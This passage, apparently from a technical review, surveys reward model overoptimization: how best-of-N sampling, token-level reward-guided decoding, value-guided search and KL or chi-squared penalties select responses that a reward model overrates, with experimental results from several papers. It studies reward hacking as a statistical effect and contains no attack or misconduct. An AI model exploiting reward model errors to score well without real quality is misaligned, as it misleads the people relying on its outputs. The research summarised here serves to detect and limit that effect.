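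In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty gave no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping early. True quality depended on how far the language model had moved from its starting point, with or without a penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

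Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause quality to decline, yet Gao and colleagues found a decline, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appear to be light-tailed. To explain this, Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on quality. In their example, a reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly but makes large, normally distributed errors on mediocre ones, those with quality between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of quality. As the threshold for acceptance rises, almost every accepted response is a mediocre one with a large positive error, so average quality cannot end up above 1, even though far better responses exist.

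The 2022 experiment is weaker evidence about human judgment, because the 6-billion-parameter stand-in also makes mistakes. In one published example, the question was what is full of holes but still holds water. At N = 10 the sampler returned the right answer, "A sponge", which the stand-in scored at 0.48. At N = 30,000 it returned a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which the stand-in scored higher, at 0.55. The large and small reward models also came from the same family of language models and may share errors.

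Later work found the same pattern in other settings, though quality did not always decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from reinforcement learning to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues trained models with 9 billion parameters or more on mathematics, code and chat. Rewards kept rising during training while benchmark results levelled off, which the selection effect alone could produce.

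### More comparisons allow a longer search

Gao and colleagues found that more training data raised the peak, but they had no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they tried values of N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the best true quality.

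That peak grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Without label noise, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest reward model, a formula based on log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth with a theory that treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality. The theory assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses they don't include. M comparisons therefore provide information about at most 2M responses, and the quality of the best of 2M draws grows only with the square root of log M. They conclude that the KL divergence a system can safely use grows with log M. Ten times as many comparisons would then raise that limit by about 2.3, which for best-of-N means roughly ten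 times as many samples. Real reward models generalise to unseen responses, but the theory includes this only as a crude overlap between prompts. The experiment also provides little evidence about unfamiliar text, because the test prompts resembled the training prompts and the same language model wrote all the responses.

### Finding the turning point

Khalaf and colleagues studied when best-of-N improves true quality and when it starts to reduce it. They replace each score with its percentile among the reference model's responses, which doesn't change the response best-of-N selects because only the ranking matters. The effect on true quality then depends on how average true quality varies with the percentile. If it rises throughout the range, a larger N always helps, and if it falls throughout, any selection hurts. If it rises over most of the range but falls among the highest-scoring responses,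 true quality under best-of-N first rises and then falls as N grows. It can also fall first and then rise.

As N grows, true quality is guaranteed to have at most one turning point only if average quality changes direction at most once as the score percentile rises. They state a theorem that guarantees this for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose average quality is 2 below the median score, 3 from there to the 90th percentile, 2 from there to the 99.9th, and 4 above that. The average quality of best-of-N then rises to 2.61 at N = 3, falls to 2.09 at N = 40, and rises again to 3.26 at N = 1,000.

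Their method for finding the turning point, HedgeTune, needs a sample of responses with both a score and a measurement of true quality, perhaps from a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use. It converts the scores to percentiles, written as u between 0 and 1, and looks for the N at which the average of

true quality × (1/N + log u)

over best-of-N's winners is zero. The bracket is negative for low percentiles and positive for high ones. At N = 100 it changes sign at the 99th percentile, so a slightly larger N takes probability from responses below that point and gives it to responses above it. Where the average is zero, the exchange no longer changes true quality. A standard numerical search finds this value without generating new responses for each N. If there are several turning points, as in the example above, the search could settle on N = 3 and miss the much better responses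 at N = 1,000.

HedgeTune can also tune a softer version of best-of-N, which draws N responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). The choice is nearly random when λ is small and close to ordinary best-of-N when λ is large. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and quality among the top 5%. Once N reached about 50, the tuned soft version's true quality was about 10% higher than that of ordinary best-of-N.

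They also trained reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, AlpacaRM, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses per prompt. Where true quality rose and then fell, HedgeTune found settings close to those that gave the highest quality. Where a reward model's higher scores went with lower true quality throughout, the best λ was zero, which ignores the scores.

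HedgeTune uses one setting, based on the average over its calibration sample. A prompt on which the reward model is unusually unreliable may need a much smaller N than is best on average, and if the sample contains few such prompts, the calibration will not show this.

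## What changes when the reward model steers each step of generation?

Best-of-N applies the reward model once, to finished responses. Token-level guidance applies it while the language model is still writing. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, describe a simple version, which they used to steer text away from toxicity and towards a positive or negative tone. For each new token, the sampler:

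1. takes the k tokens with the highest probabilities under the reference model;
2. adds each one to the text so far and scores the resulting prefix, meaning the unfinished response up to that point;
3. adds β times the score to the logarithm of the token's probability;
4. converts the totals back into probabilities and draws a token.

Here β multiplies the score, so a larger β strengthens the steering, the reverse of its effect in the KL penalty. Suppose the text so far is "The film was", k is 3 and β is 3.

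| Next token | Reference probability | Score of prefix | Probability × exp(3 × score) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | 60% | 0.5 | 2.69 | 59% |
| dull | 30% | 0.1 | 0.40 | 9% |
| superb | 10% | 0.9 | 1.49 | 32% |

This step has a KL divergence of 0.26 from the reference model. KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so 50 such steps would give about 13, above the limit of 8.2 for best-of-N with 10,000 samples. Most real steps shift the probabilities less, because the candidates often have similar scores.

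Guidance can build responses that best-of-N would almost never find. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) shows that this advantage can grow exponentially with the length of the response. If a good response needs the right choice at 30 tokens, and the reference model makes each choice correctly half the time, only about one draft in a billion gets all 30 right. A guided sampler only has to double the probability of the right choice at each of those tokens, from one half to one.

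Restricting each step to likely tokens helps keep the text fluent. *SyRuP* (2026), a method for making models follow their operator's instructions, also intervenes only among tokens that are already plausible. Even with this restriction, many slightly unusual choices in a row can produce a very unusual response.

### Scores for unfinished text

Guidance also creates a shift that best-of-N avoids, because the reward model has to score prefixes, while ordinary training uses only its scores for finished responses. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on finished responses and still give prefixes arbitrary scores, because prefix scores don't appear in the loss.

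Suppose someone asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer, and two scorings agree on the score of each of two finished responses. The two scorings then have the same training loss.

| Text | Scoring A | Scoring B |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, if you cool it quickly." | 2 | 2 |
| "No, it always goes bad." | −1 | −1 |
| "Yes" (unfinished) | 0 | −1 |
| "No" (unfinished) | 0 | 2 |

Best-of-N ranks the first response higher under either scoring. With token-level guidance at β = 1 and equal reference probabilities for the two opening words, each word has a 50% chance of being chosen under scoring A, while "No" has a 95% chance under scoring B.

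The proof shows only what training permits. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) measured how well real reward models rank responses from only the first half of each. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model picked the preferred response 92.6% of the time from the full texts but 51.1% from the halves, barely better than guessing. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 93.5% and 60.1%. Some loss is unavoidable, since the decisive mistake may come in the second half. But with a different training method, the same two models reached 84.7% and 88.9% on the halves, so the first halves contained most of the information needed to rank the responses.

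*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports more favourable results for ordinary reward models. On 50 prompts, one model's scores for the first block of text had a correlation of 0.51 with its final scores, rising to 0.97 by the third block. Part of that correlation may come from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing the next token. Rashid and colleagues also found that an ordinary reward model agreed with human judgments on 43% to 50% of prefixes and 80% of finished summaries, but they used only 40 pairs and two people.

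### What should a prefix score mean?

One repair is to train the reward model on prefixes. Deng and Raffel had texts with ratings, so they trained their model to predict the final rating from every prefix, giving later prefixes more weight. Rashid and colleagues had comparisons between responses, so they cut both responses at the same length and labeled the beginning of the preferred one as better. This label is often wrong for a single pair, since a good answer can start badly. With enough data, though, the gap between two beginnings' scores reflects how often responses with one beginning beat responses with the other. The scores therefore depend on which continuations the dataset contains.

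Another repair is to score a prefix by predicting the average final score of its continuations. An earlier method, controlled decoding, does this by sampling continuations from the reference model. Nikulkov instead adds two penalties to the usual loss, one for differences between a prefix's score and the final score, and one for differences between the scores of neighbouring prefixes. When a response listing Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8, the score dropped sharply at that token and partly recovered as later numbers were correct. The method assumes that the rest of the response will resemble continuations in the training data. It also helped some small models much less. For a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy on halves of responses rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%. Nikulkov tested the scores in reinforcement learning and in finding errors in mathematical solutions. The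 results are encouraging, but they don't test token-level steering. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) applies the same idea to mathematics, where a prefix's score is the probability that the final answer will be correct.

Scoring a prefix by the average reward of its completions can steer the sampler away from the best response. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. One prefix leads equally often to a response scoring 6 and a response scoring −6, while another always leads to a response scoring 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so guidance favours the second prefix. They propose scoring each prefix by its best possible completion instead, which gives 6 and 4. Searching every completion is impossible, so they train each prefix's score to match the highest score among its one-token extensions.

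Which scoring is better depends on how the sampler will choose the remaining tokens. If the reference model finishes the response unaided, the second prefix is the better bet. If later guidance can reliably avoid the bad ending, the first one is. The KL-regularised target falls between these cases. Rohatgi and colleagues show that token-level guidance reproduces it exactly if

exp(β × prefix score) = average of exp(β × final score) over the reference model's continuations

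The first prefix scores 5.3 when β = 1 and 1.7 when β = 0.1. The second scores 4 in both cases, so it ranks below the first when β = 1 and above it when β = 0.1. Scoring a prefix by its best completion is also more prone to the winner's curse than scoring it by the average of its completions.

In 2025, Rashid and colleagues compared these methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogue, using a separate reward model to score the results.

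| Source of prefix scores | Summaries | Dialogue | Minutes to write 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.98 | 1.18 | 2 |
| Reward model trained on finished responses | 1.46 | 1.41 | 32 |
| Predicted average score | 1.15 | 1.24 | 29 |
| Training on prefixes | 1.56 | 1.63 | 31 |
| Best completion | 2.05 | 1.80 | 5 |

The last method is fast because it scores every possible next token in one pass. Its lead on summaries is fairly clear, but the methods' ranking on dialogue is uncertain because the standard errors there are as high as 0.18. An ordinary reward model still improved the average and did better than predicting the average score, even though its scores for prefixes could in theory be anything.

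That comparison leaves out best-of-N, which the 2024 experiments included. Guidance with training on prefixes scored 2.36 on summaries, against 2.2 for the best of 10 samples. On dialogue it scored −0.88 against 0.17, and on general instructions 0.21 against 1.15. Guidance took much less compute when the reward model was small, but best-of-N usually scored higher.

### Value models and search

PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a value model alongside the language model to predict the reward that a partial response will eventually receive. Developers usually discard the value model after training. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) kept it and combined it with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores several continuations before choosing each token. When they asked for positive text after a negative opening, the success rate rose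 from 52% to 87%.

The search seems to have mattered as much as the value model. On chatbot prompts, the average reward was 1.72 for the PPO model alone and 1.75 with the value model and search. Replacing the value model with the reward model lowered it to 1.70, while keeping the value model but dropping the search lowered it to 0.89. The version without search sampled among likely tokens according to their values alone, so it was a harsher test than ordinary token-level guidance. The paper's rough estimate is that search with 50 simulations per token makes generation about 100 times slower, though reusing parts of the search reduces this.

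Steering can also act on long blocks of text. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value model on 2.5 million solutions to math problems to predict whether a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters will finish a partial solution correctly. Their search generates two continuations of 4,096 tokens for each partial solution, keeps the higher-scoring half of all the continuations, and repeats. It then adds up the scores of the finished solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

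With a budget of 256 solutions, this method solved 45.7% of problems from four competitions. Taking the same weighted vote among independently written solutions solved 43.2%, and an unweighted vote solved 39.7%. Blocks shorter than 4,096 tokens did worse. Search did not show the same benefit when the final answer was the highest-scoring solution instead of the winner of a vote. Search also helped with an ordinary reward model trained on finished solutions, raising the share of problems solved from 40.6% to 42.3%, which suggests that the model's scores for long prefixes were somewhat informative.

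The value model helped less with a stronger language model. Guided search scored 5.9 points higher than an unweighted vote with a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.4 points higher with a 14-billion-parameter one. On one of the four competitions, the larger model scored 7.4 points lower with guidance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's reasoning was increasingly unlike the value model's training data, which contained continuations from a much smaller model. The larger model also had half the search budget, which may explain part of the difference.

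### Small errors over many tokens

A small error in the value estimates for prefixes can have a large effect because the sampler uses these estimates at every step. Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with strings made of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, where every string without a *c* is equally good. The correct sampler picks *a* and *b* equally often. If the value estimate, which multiplies each token's probability, is 10% too high for every prefix ending in *a*, the sampler picks *a* 52.4% of the time.

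One measure of the error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is about 19% for strings of 100 letters, 55% for 1,000 and 98% for 10,000. Every string is still good, so the error reduces variety but not quality. An error that favoured worse tokens would build up with length in the same way.

In another of their examples, the score is correct but arrives one token late. All the candidates for the next token then have the same score, so guidance has no effect. Real prefix scores could have this problem wherever the value of a choice becomes clear only later.

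Diffusion language models start with masked positions and fill them in gradually, so their unfinished text has gaps. Guided versions usually recalculate the guidance after each token. *FastGuide* (2026) saves time by reusing one calculation for several tokens, so the guidance for the later ones doesn't reflect the earlier ones.

### Responses whose merit appears late

A low prefix score can make a good response very unlikely before the model has generated the part that shows why it is good. Suppose a proof begins with an odd substitution whose purpose becomes clear only ten lines later. The reference model starts this way 10% of the time, but the prefix scores two points below the usual opening. With β = 2, guidance divides the odds of this opening by about 55, which lowers its probability to 0.2%. The chance that at least one of 16 guided responses starts this way is about 3%.

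There is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 unguided drafts contains the proof. Best-of-N would then score the finished proof, including the explanation of the substitution. The score could still be wrong, but it would take the late part of the argument into account. With guided sampling, even a reward model that scores finished proofs perfectly can't help if the sampler never produces this one.

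This can happen even when the prefix score is accurate. If most attempts that begin with the odd substitution fail, a low average score is correct, but guidance based on it still keeps the model from reaching the rare attempt that succeeds.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. With a single sample, guided search led unguided sampling by over 20% in some settings. As the number of samples grew, unguided sampling caught up and then overtook it, and guided search fell further behind on harder problems. The search by Wang and colleagues kept improving with larger budgets, but it used much longer blocks and a final vote.

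A sampler can reduce the damage by waiting longer before it chooses which partial responses to keep. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo, which develops many partial responses in parallel and repeatedly replaces the less promising ones with copies of the more promising ones. One version looks ahead before weighting the partial responses, so each weight is based on more of the response.

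At each step, Rohatgi and colleagues' sampler either adds a token or deletes the last one, and deletion is more likely when the possible extensions look poor compared with the current prefix. The sampler can therefore undo a bad choice even if the low score comes one token late. If the scores of finished responses are exact and the value estimates for prefixes are off by at most a fixed factor, the sampler approaches the intended distribution without errors building up over the length of the response. But the number of steps their proof requires grows with the fourth power of that factor. For an opening underrated by a factor of 55, like the odd substitution, that means about nine million times as many steps.

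## Why does staying close to familiar responses exclude good new ones?

A penalty for moving away from the reference model holds back rare responses whether they are good or bad. For example, a reference model might have three possible responses to a prompt: a common one with probability 0.9, a less common one with probability 0.099, and a rare one with probability 0.001. A reward model scores them 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first two scores are correct, but the rare response's true quality could be either 1.0 or 0.

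| Method | Usual | Less usual | Rare | Average true quality if the rare response is worth 1 | Average true quality if it is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model alone | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 50.6% | 41.1% | 8.3% | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.1 | 71.7% | 27.7% | 0.6% | 0.56 | 0.55 |

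If the rare response is excellent, both penalties lose most of the improvement that best-of-1,000 achieves. If it is worthless, both penalties still do slightly better than no selection, while best-of-1,000 does much worse. Each method returns the rare response equally often in both cases, because the methods use only the response's rarity and score, which don't change.

The best of these three methods depends on how likely the high score is to be correct. The chi-squared penalty gives the highest expected quality if that probability is below about 15%, the KL penalty if it is between 15% and 52%, and best-of-1,000 if it is higher. None of the methods estimates this probability, so a developer who sets one N or one β for all prompts is in effect assuming the same probability for every rare response.

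### How the chi-squared penalty works

Chi-squared divergence takes the ratio of each response's new probability to its reference probability, subtracts 1, squares the result, and averages over the reference model's responses. Because of the squaring, it penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses more than KL divergence does.

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argued that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization, and used a chi-squared penalty to train language models on comparisons. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, applied the same penalty to sampling, with no change to the model's weights. They halve the divergence, multiply it by β and subtract it from the average score. The best distribution is then

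new probability = reference probability × max(0, (score − λ) / β)

where λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula gives zero probability to any response that scores below the cutoff.

In the example, all three responses score above the cutoff, so λ is the reference model's average score minus β, which is 0.52 − 0.1 = 0.42. The formula multiplies the probability of the usual response by 0.8, the less usual one by 2.8 and the rare one by 5.8. The rare response's probability therefore rises from 0.1% to only 0.6%.

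These multipliers grow linearly with the score, while those of the KL penalty grow exponentially. For scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the chi-squared penalty can make a response at most 11 times as common, compared with up to about 22,000 times under the KL penalty. A perfect response that the reference model writes once in a million tries could reach about 2% of the output under the KL penalty, but at most about one response in 90,000 under the chi-squared penalty.

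The same β can make one penalty stronger than the other, so comparing them at the same average score is fairer. Both give an average score of 0.62 when β is 0.037 for the chi-squared penalty and 0.1 for the KL penalty. At these settings, the less usual response is returned 58% of the time under the chi-squared penalty and the rare one 1.4% of the time, compared with 41% and 8.3% under the KL penalty. If the rare response is worthless, average true quality is 0.61 under the chi-squared penalty and 0.54 under the KL penalty.

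So at equal average score, the chi-squared penalty is safer here, because most of its improvement comes from the moderately unusual response. For the same reason, it rarely returns the very unusual one. Returning that response half the time requires a β of about 0.06 with the KL penalty and about 0.0006 with the chi-squared penalty.

### Coverage

Coverage is how much probability the reference model gives to the good responses one hopes to find. Huang and colleagues measure it by comparing the reference model with a target, meaning a system whose quality one would like to match:

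coverage coefficient = average of (target probability / reference probability) over the target's responses

A high coefficient means poor coverage. In the example, a target that always gives the rare response has a coefficient of 1 / 0.001 = 1,000, and one that always gives the less usual response has a coefficient of about 10. The reference model has a coefficient of 1. The coefficient equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence between the target and the reference model, when the divergence is defined without a factor of 1/2.

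Coverage matters because a reward model can be accurate on average but very wrong about a rare response. Huang and colleagues measure accuracy for each prompt as the root-mean-square error of the scores over the reference model's own responses. Suppose the rare response in the example is worthless but the reward model gives it the highest possible score. The root-mean-square error is still only 0.032, because the mistake affects one response in a thousand.

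More generally, if the root-mean-square error is ε, the error on a response with probability p can be as large as ε / √p. If ε is 0.01, the error on the rare response can be up to 0.32, so its true quality could be 0.68 despite its perfect score. That is slightly below the true quality of the less usual response.

Huang and colleagues prove that no sampling method can avoid this problem if it knows only the reference model's probabilities and the reward model's scores. For any method, and any achievable coverage coefficient of 16 or more, there is a case where the method's average true quality falls short of the target's by at least

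¼ × √(coverage coefficient × ε²)

Drawing more samples doesn't lower this limit, because they add scores but no information about true quality. The result describes the worst case among all reward models with the same average error, so it doesn't show how often real reward models come close to that case. Huang and colleagues say their measure of error may make the bounds conservative.

### Balancing two risks in best-of-N

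For best-of-N, they also prove an upper limit on the shortfall from the target. With scores between 0 and 1, and without constants and logarithms, it is

coverage coefficient / N + √(N × ε²)

The first term reflects the risk that none of the N samples is as good as the target's responses, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term reflects the risk of choosing a response because the reward model overrated it. It grows with the square root of N because best-of-N's chi-squared divergence grows roughly in proportion to N, and the average error can grow with the square root of that divergence.

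With a coverage coefficient of 10 and an error of 0.01, the two terms balance as follows.

| N | Risk of missing good responses | Risk from errors in the scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The total is lowest near N = 160. If the target were the rare response, with a coefficient of 1,000, the best N would be about 3,400 and the total would be 0.88. On a scale from 0 to 1, that guarantees almost nothing. The coefficient and the error both vary by prompt, and Huang and colleagues point out that a developer may have no way to know the safe N for each one.

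For any N above a small minimum, Huang and colleagues construct a case where best-of-N loses about as much as the second term allows, so the risk from errors is not just a weakness of the proof. Even with the ideal N, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-N shrinks only in proportion to ε to the power 2/3. Cutting the reward model's error to a tenth therefore reduces this shortfall by a factor of less than five, whereas with a better method the same cut could reduce it tenfold.

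Best-of-N does much better when no response is more than moderately more common under the target than under the reference model. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, and the target returns only its correct solutions, in their original proportions. Each correct solution is then ten times as common under the target. A few dozen samples from the reference model will almost certainly include a correct solution, and best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to the best guarantee any method can offer.

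The coverage coefficient is an average, so it can indicate good coverage even when the response that matters most is covered very poorly. This can happen when a target makes a few very rare responses much more common but otherwise resembles the reference model. For example, if the target raises one response's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the coefficient is only about 2, although that response has become a thousand times as common.

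### Sampling with a chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues call their method InferenceTimePessimism. Pessimism here means limiting a score's influence where the reward model may be wrong. The method takes a value for β and a number of samples N, and works as follows:

1. It draws N responses from the reference model and scores them.
2. It finds the cutoff λ at which max(0, (score − λ) / β) averages 1 over those responses. To do this, it sorts the scores and calculates λ as if every response were above the cutoff. If the lowest score falls below λ, it leaves that score out and recalculates, until all the remaining scores are above the cutoff.
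3. It draws new responses one at a time. It accepts each with probability (score − λ) / (highest possible score − λ), and never accepts one that scores below the cutoff.
4. It returns the first response that it accepts. If it rejects N in a row, it returns one further draw from the reference model.

With β = 0.1, the method accepts the usual response in the example 14% of the time when it draws it, the less usual one 48% of the time, and the rare one every time. On average it accepts a response after about six draws. It seldom draws the rare response that early, so the rare response makes up only 0.6% of the output, even if the method drew 1,000 responses to calculate the cutoff.

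InferenceTimePessimism separates the two effects that N has in best-of-N. A larger N makes the cutoff more accurate and makes it more likely that the method accepts something, but the distribution it aims for depends only on β. Without constants, and for a large enough N, Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most

√(coverage coefficient × ε²) + β × coverage coefficient + ε² / β

The middle term is the loss from holding back good responses, and the last is the loss from relying on wrong scores. Setting β to ε divided by the square root of the coverage coefficient balances them. The total is then proportional to the lower limit for every method, so no other method can improve on this worst-case guarantee by more than a constant factor. For a coefficient of 10 and an error of 0.01, β is about 0.003 and each of the two terms is about 0.03. The omitted constants could differ from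 those for best-of-N, so these figures don't show how much better the method would be in practice.

The guarantee also holds however large N becomes. If accuracy starts above the guaranteed level, it can still fall as N grows, but not below that level. For some problems, no value of β gives a KL penalty the same guarantee. Rejection sampling from the KL-regularised target can also take about exp(1 / β) draws, or 22,000 for β = 0.1.

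The best β depends on which response the developer wants. With an error of 0.01, the formula gives a β of about 0.003 if the target is the less usual response in the example, and the method then returns the rare response 10% of the time. If the target is the rare response, the formula gives a β of about 0.0003, and the method returns it 95% of the time. So a chi-squared penalty can allow very unusual responses, but only if the developer chooses β with them in mind. To do this, the developer must know the coverage coefficient and the reward model's error, and usually knows neither.

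### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), the harder MATH problems, and college mathematics and chemistry questions. They generated about 20,000 responses per question and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them. Both methods could use up to 8,192 responses. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy for one reference model, Mistral 7B, compared with returning a single random response.

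| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4B | +4.2 | −12.1 | +10.3 | −20.1 |
| Gemma, 2B | +25.4 | +22.5 | +46.2 | +47.5 |
| Llama, 3B | +57.3 | +58.3 | +129.6 | +133.1 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | +53.2 | +63.7 | +91.4 | +102.1 |

Pessimism prevented a real loss with the weak OpenAssistant reward model. When the reward model was ArmoRM, GSM8K scores were about ten points lower with pessimism than without it, and the standard errors were just under two points. The differences on MATH are less certain because the standard errors are about six to twelve points.

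Results with three other reference models followed a similar pattern. Across all 44 combinations of reference model, task and reward model, pessimism had the higher average in 28 and best-of-N in 15, with one tie. With the OpenAssistant reward model, pessimism was ahead in 10 of the 11 combinations and tied in the other. With ArmoRM, however, best-of-N was ahead in 7 of the 11. Many of these differences are small compared with their standard errors.

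The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues report the pessimistic method's results for the best β they tried but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They say that best-of-N with a well-chosen N performs about as well as their method, and they attribute this to the tasks, where answers are either right or wrong, so best-of-N should be close to optimal. They also ran a small trial on general instructions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but the results were too noisy to separate the methods. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about open-ended requests, where a good but unusual response could matter most.

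The method reduced overoptimization for a fairly wide range of β, but avoiding it entirely usually required tuning β carefully. A small enough β makes the method behave almost like best-of-N, so the loss with ArmoRM probably occurred because the experiments didn't test small enough values of β.

Huang and colleagues also examined one GSM8K problem on which ArmoRM scored a correct solution higher than every wrong one. Selecting more strongly for high scores can only help on such a problem, and a penalty has no errors to protect against. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be "overly conservative" when a reward model underestimates true quality by a wide margin.

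### Three reasons a good response does not appear

A sampler may fail to return a good response because the reference model almost never generates it, the penalty suppresses it, or the reward model gives it a low score. Someone who can recognise a good response could tell which of these is the cause by checking a large set of samples and their scores.

| Reason | What the samples contain | What could help |
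|---|---|---|
| Poor coverage | No good response | More samples or a better reference model |
| Suppression by the penalty | A good response with a high score, which the sampler seldom returns | A weaker penalty |
| Underrating by the reward model | A good response with a low score | A better reward model |

Poor coverage limits every method that chooses among the reference model's responses. A response with a one-in-a-million probability appears in only about 0.1% of sets of 1,000 samples. According to *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), the central premise of such methods is that the reference model already gives good responses a non-negligible probability.

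That premise is weaker for an unfamiliar prompt if the reference model has also seen few prompts like it. Suppose the model solves a familiar kind of problem one time in 10 and an unfamiliar kind one time in 1,000. If the target is the model's correct solutions, the coverage coefficient is 10 for the familiar kind and 1,000 for the unfamiliar kind. The bound that a method can guarantee on its shortfall is then ten times as large for the unfamiliar kind, even if the reward model is equally accurate on both.

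An unfamiliar prompt can make it harder to choose the penalty's strength, β. With poorer coverage, β should be smaller so that the sampler can reach rarer responses, but with larger errors in the scores, it should be larger. If the coverage coefficient rises from 10 to 1,000 and the error from 0.01 to 0.1, these effects cancel and the formula still gives a β of about 0.003. But the main term of the guarantee rises from 0.03 to 3, three times the length of the scale, so even the best available β no longer guarantees anything. Since β is unchanged, this problem can't be detected from its value.

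When the reward model underrates a good response, by contrast, a weaker penalty makes that response less likely. Suppose the rare response in the example is excellent but scores 0.4 instead of 1.0. The reference model writes it 0.1% of the time. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty lowers that to 0.02% and the chi-squared penalty lowers it to zero, because 0.4 is below the cutoff. Best-of-1,000 practically never returns it. In this case, the reference model alone is the most likely to produce the response, because any use of the scores makes it rarer.

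In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) report that an OpenAssistant reward model ranked a short, correct solution to a GSM8K problem about rodents in a pet shop 976th out of 1,000. On another problem, about laundry, its top-ranked solution was long and had the wrong answer. They chose these cases to illustrate a problem, so the cases don't show how often it occurs. A good answer to an unusual request could also be ranked too low if it isn't written in a generic style.

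### When the reference model is a poor stand-in

Both penalties use the reference model as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. So does the theory of Huang and colleagues, who measure the reward model's error on the reference model's responses. That error may be large even for the reference model's most ordinary responses if the reward model is ready-made or the prompt is unfamiliar.

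A penalty cannot keep the sampler to responses that the reward model scores accurately if the prompt itself is unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Suppose this is true of the prompt in the example, and the less usual response scores 0.7 but has a true quality of only 0.3, while the rare response has a true quality of 1.0. The reference model alone has an average true quality of 0.48. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty gives 0.46 and the chi-squared penalty gives 0.45. Both do worse than no selection because they favour a fairly common response that the reward model overrated.

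Yu and colleagues measured how large such errors may become on some kinds of prompt. They used best-of-N with one reference model and an OpenAssistant reward model. As N increased to 512, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks outside mathematics, it peaked at 17.3% and fell to 1.7%. They attribute this to the problems being much harder than those in the reward model's training data, though they did not check what that data contained.

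The reference model can also be a poor stand-in for the reward model's training data because it rarely produces some responses that the reward model can score accurately. If the reward model also learned from a stronger language model's responses, the rare response's score of 1.0 may well be reliable, but sampling with the chi-squared penalty still returns that response only 0.6% of the time. The root-mean-square error can't show that the score is reliable, because the rare response hardly affects an average over the reference model's output. A developer who measured error on the stronger model's responses could learn that a weaker penalty was safe.

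### Is the method too cautious?

Yu and colleagues call the chi-squared method "overly conservative in practice". They argue that it blocks better responses that are only slightly unfamiliar, because it restricts unfamiliar responses whether or not the reward model is likely to have misjudged them. The formula always gives the same new probability to two responses with the same reference probability and the same score, even if one is a correct proof in unusual notation and the other is nonsense that the reward model overrates because of a quirk.

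Adam Block co-wrote both the original paper and the one criticizing it. Yu and colleagues accept that the method has strong guarantees and prevents accuracy from falling as N grows. They object that it seldom beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N, which agrees with the results Huang and colleagues reported. Yu and colleagues compare directly with the chi-squared method only on GSM8K, and they present the comparison only as a graph. Hsu and colleagues similarly argue that pessimistic methods "often stifle the exploration needed" to find high-quality responses.

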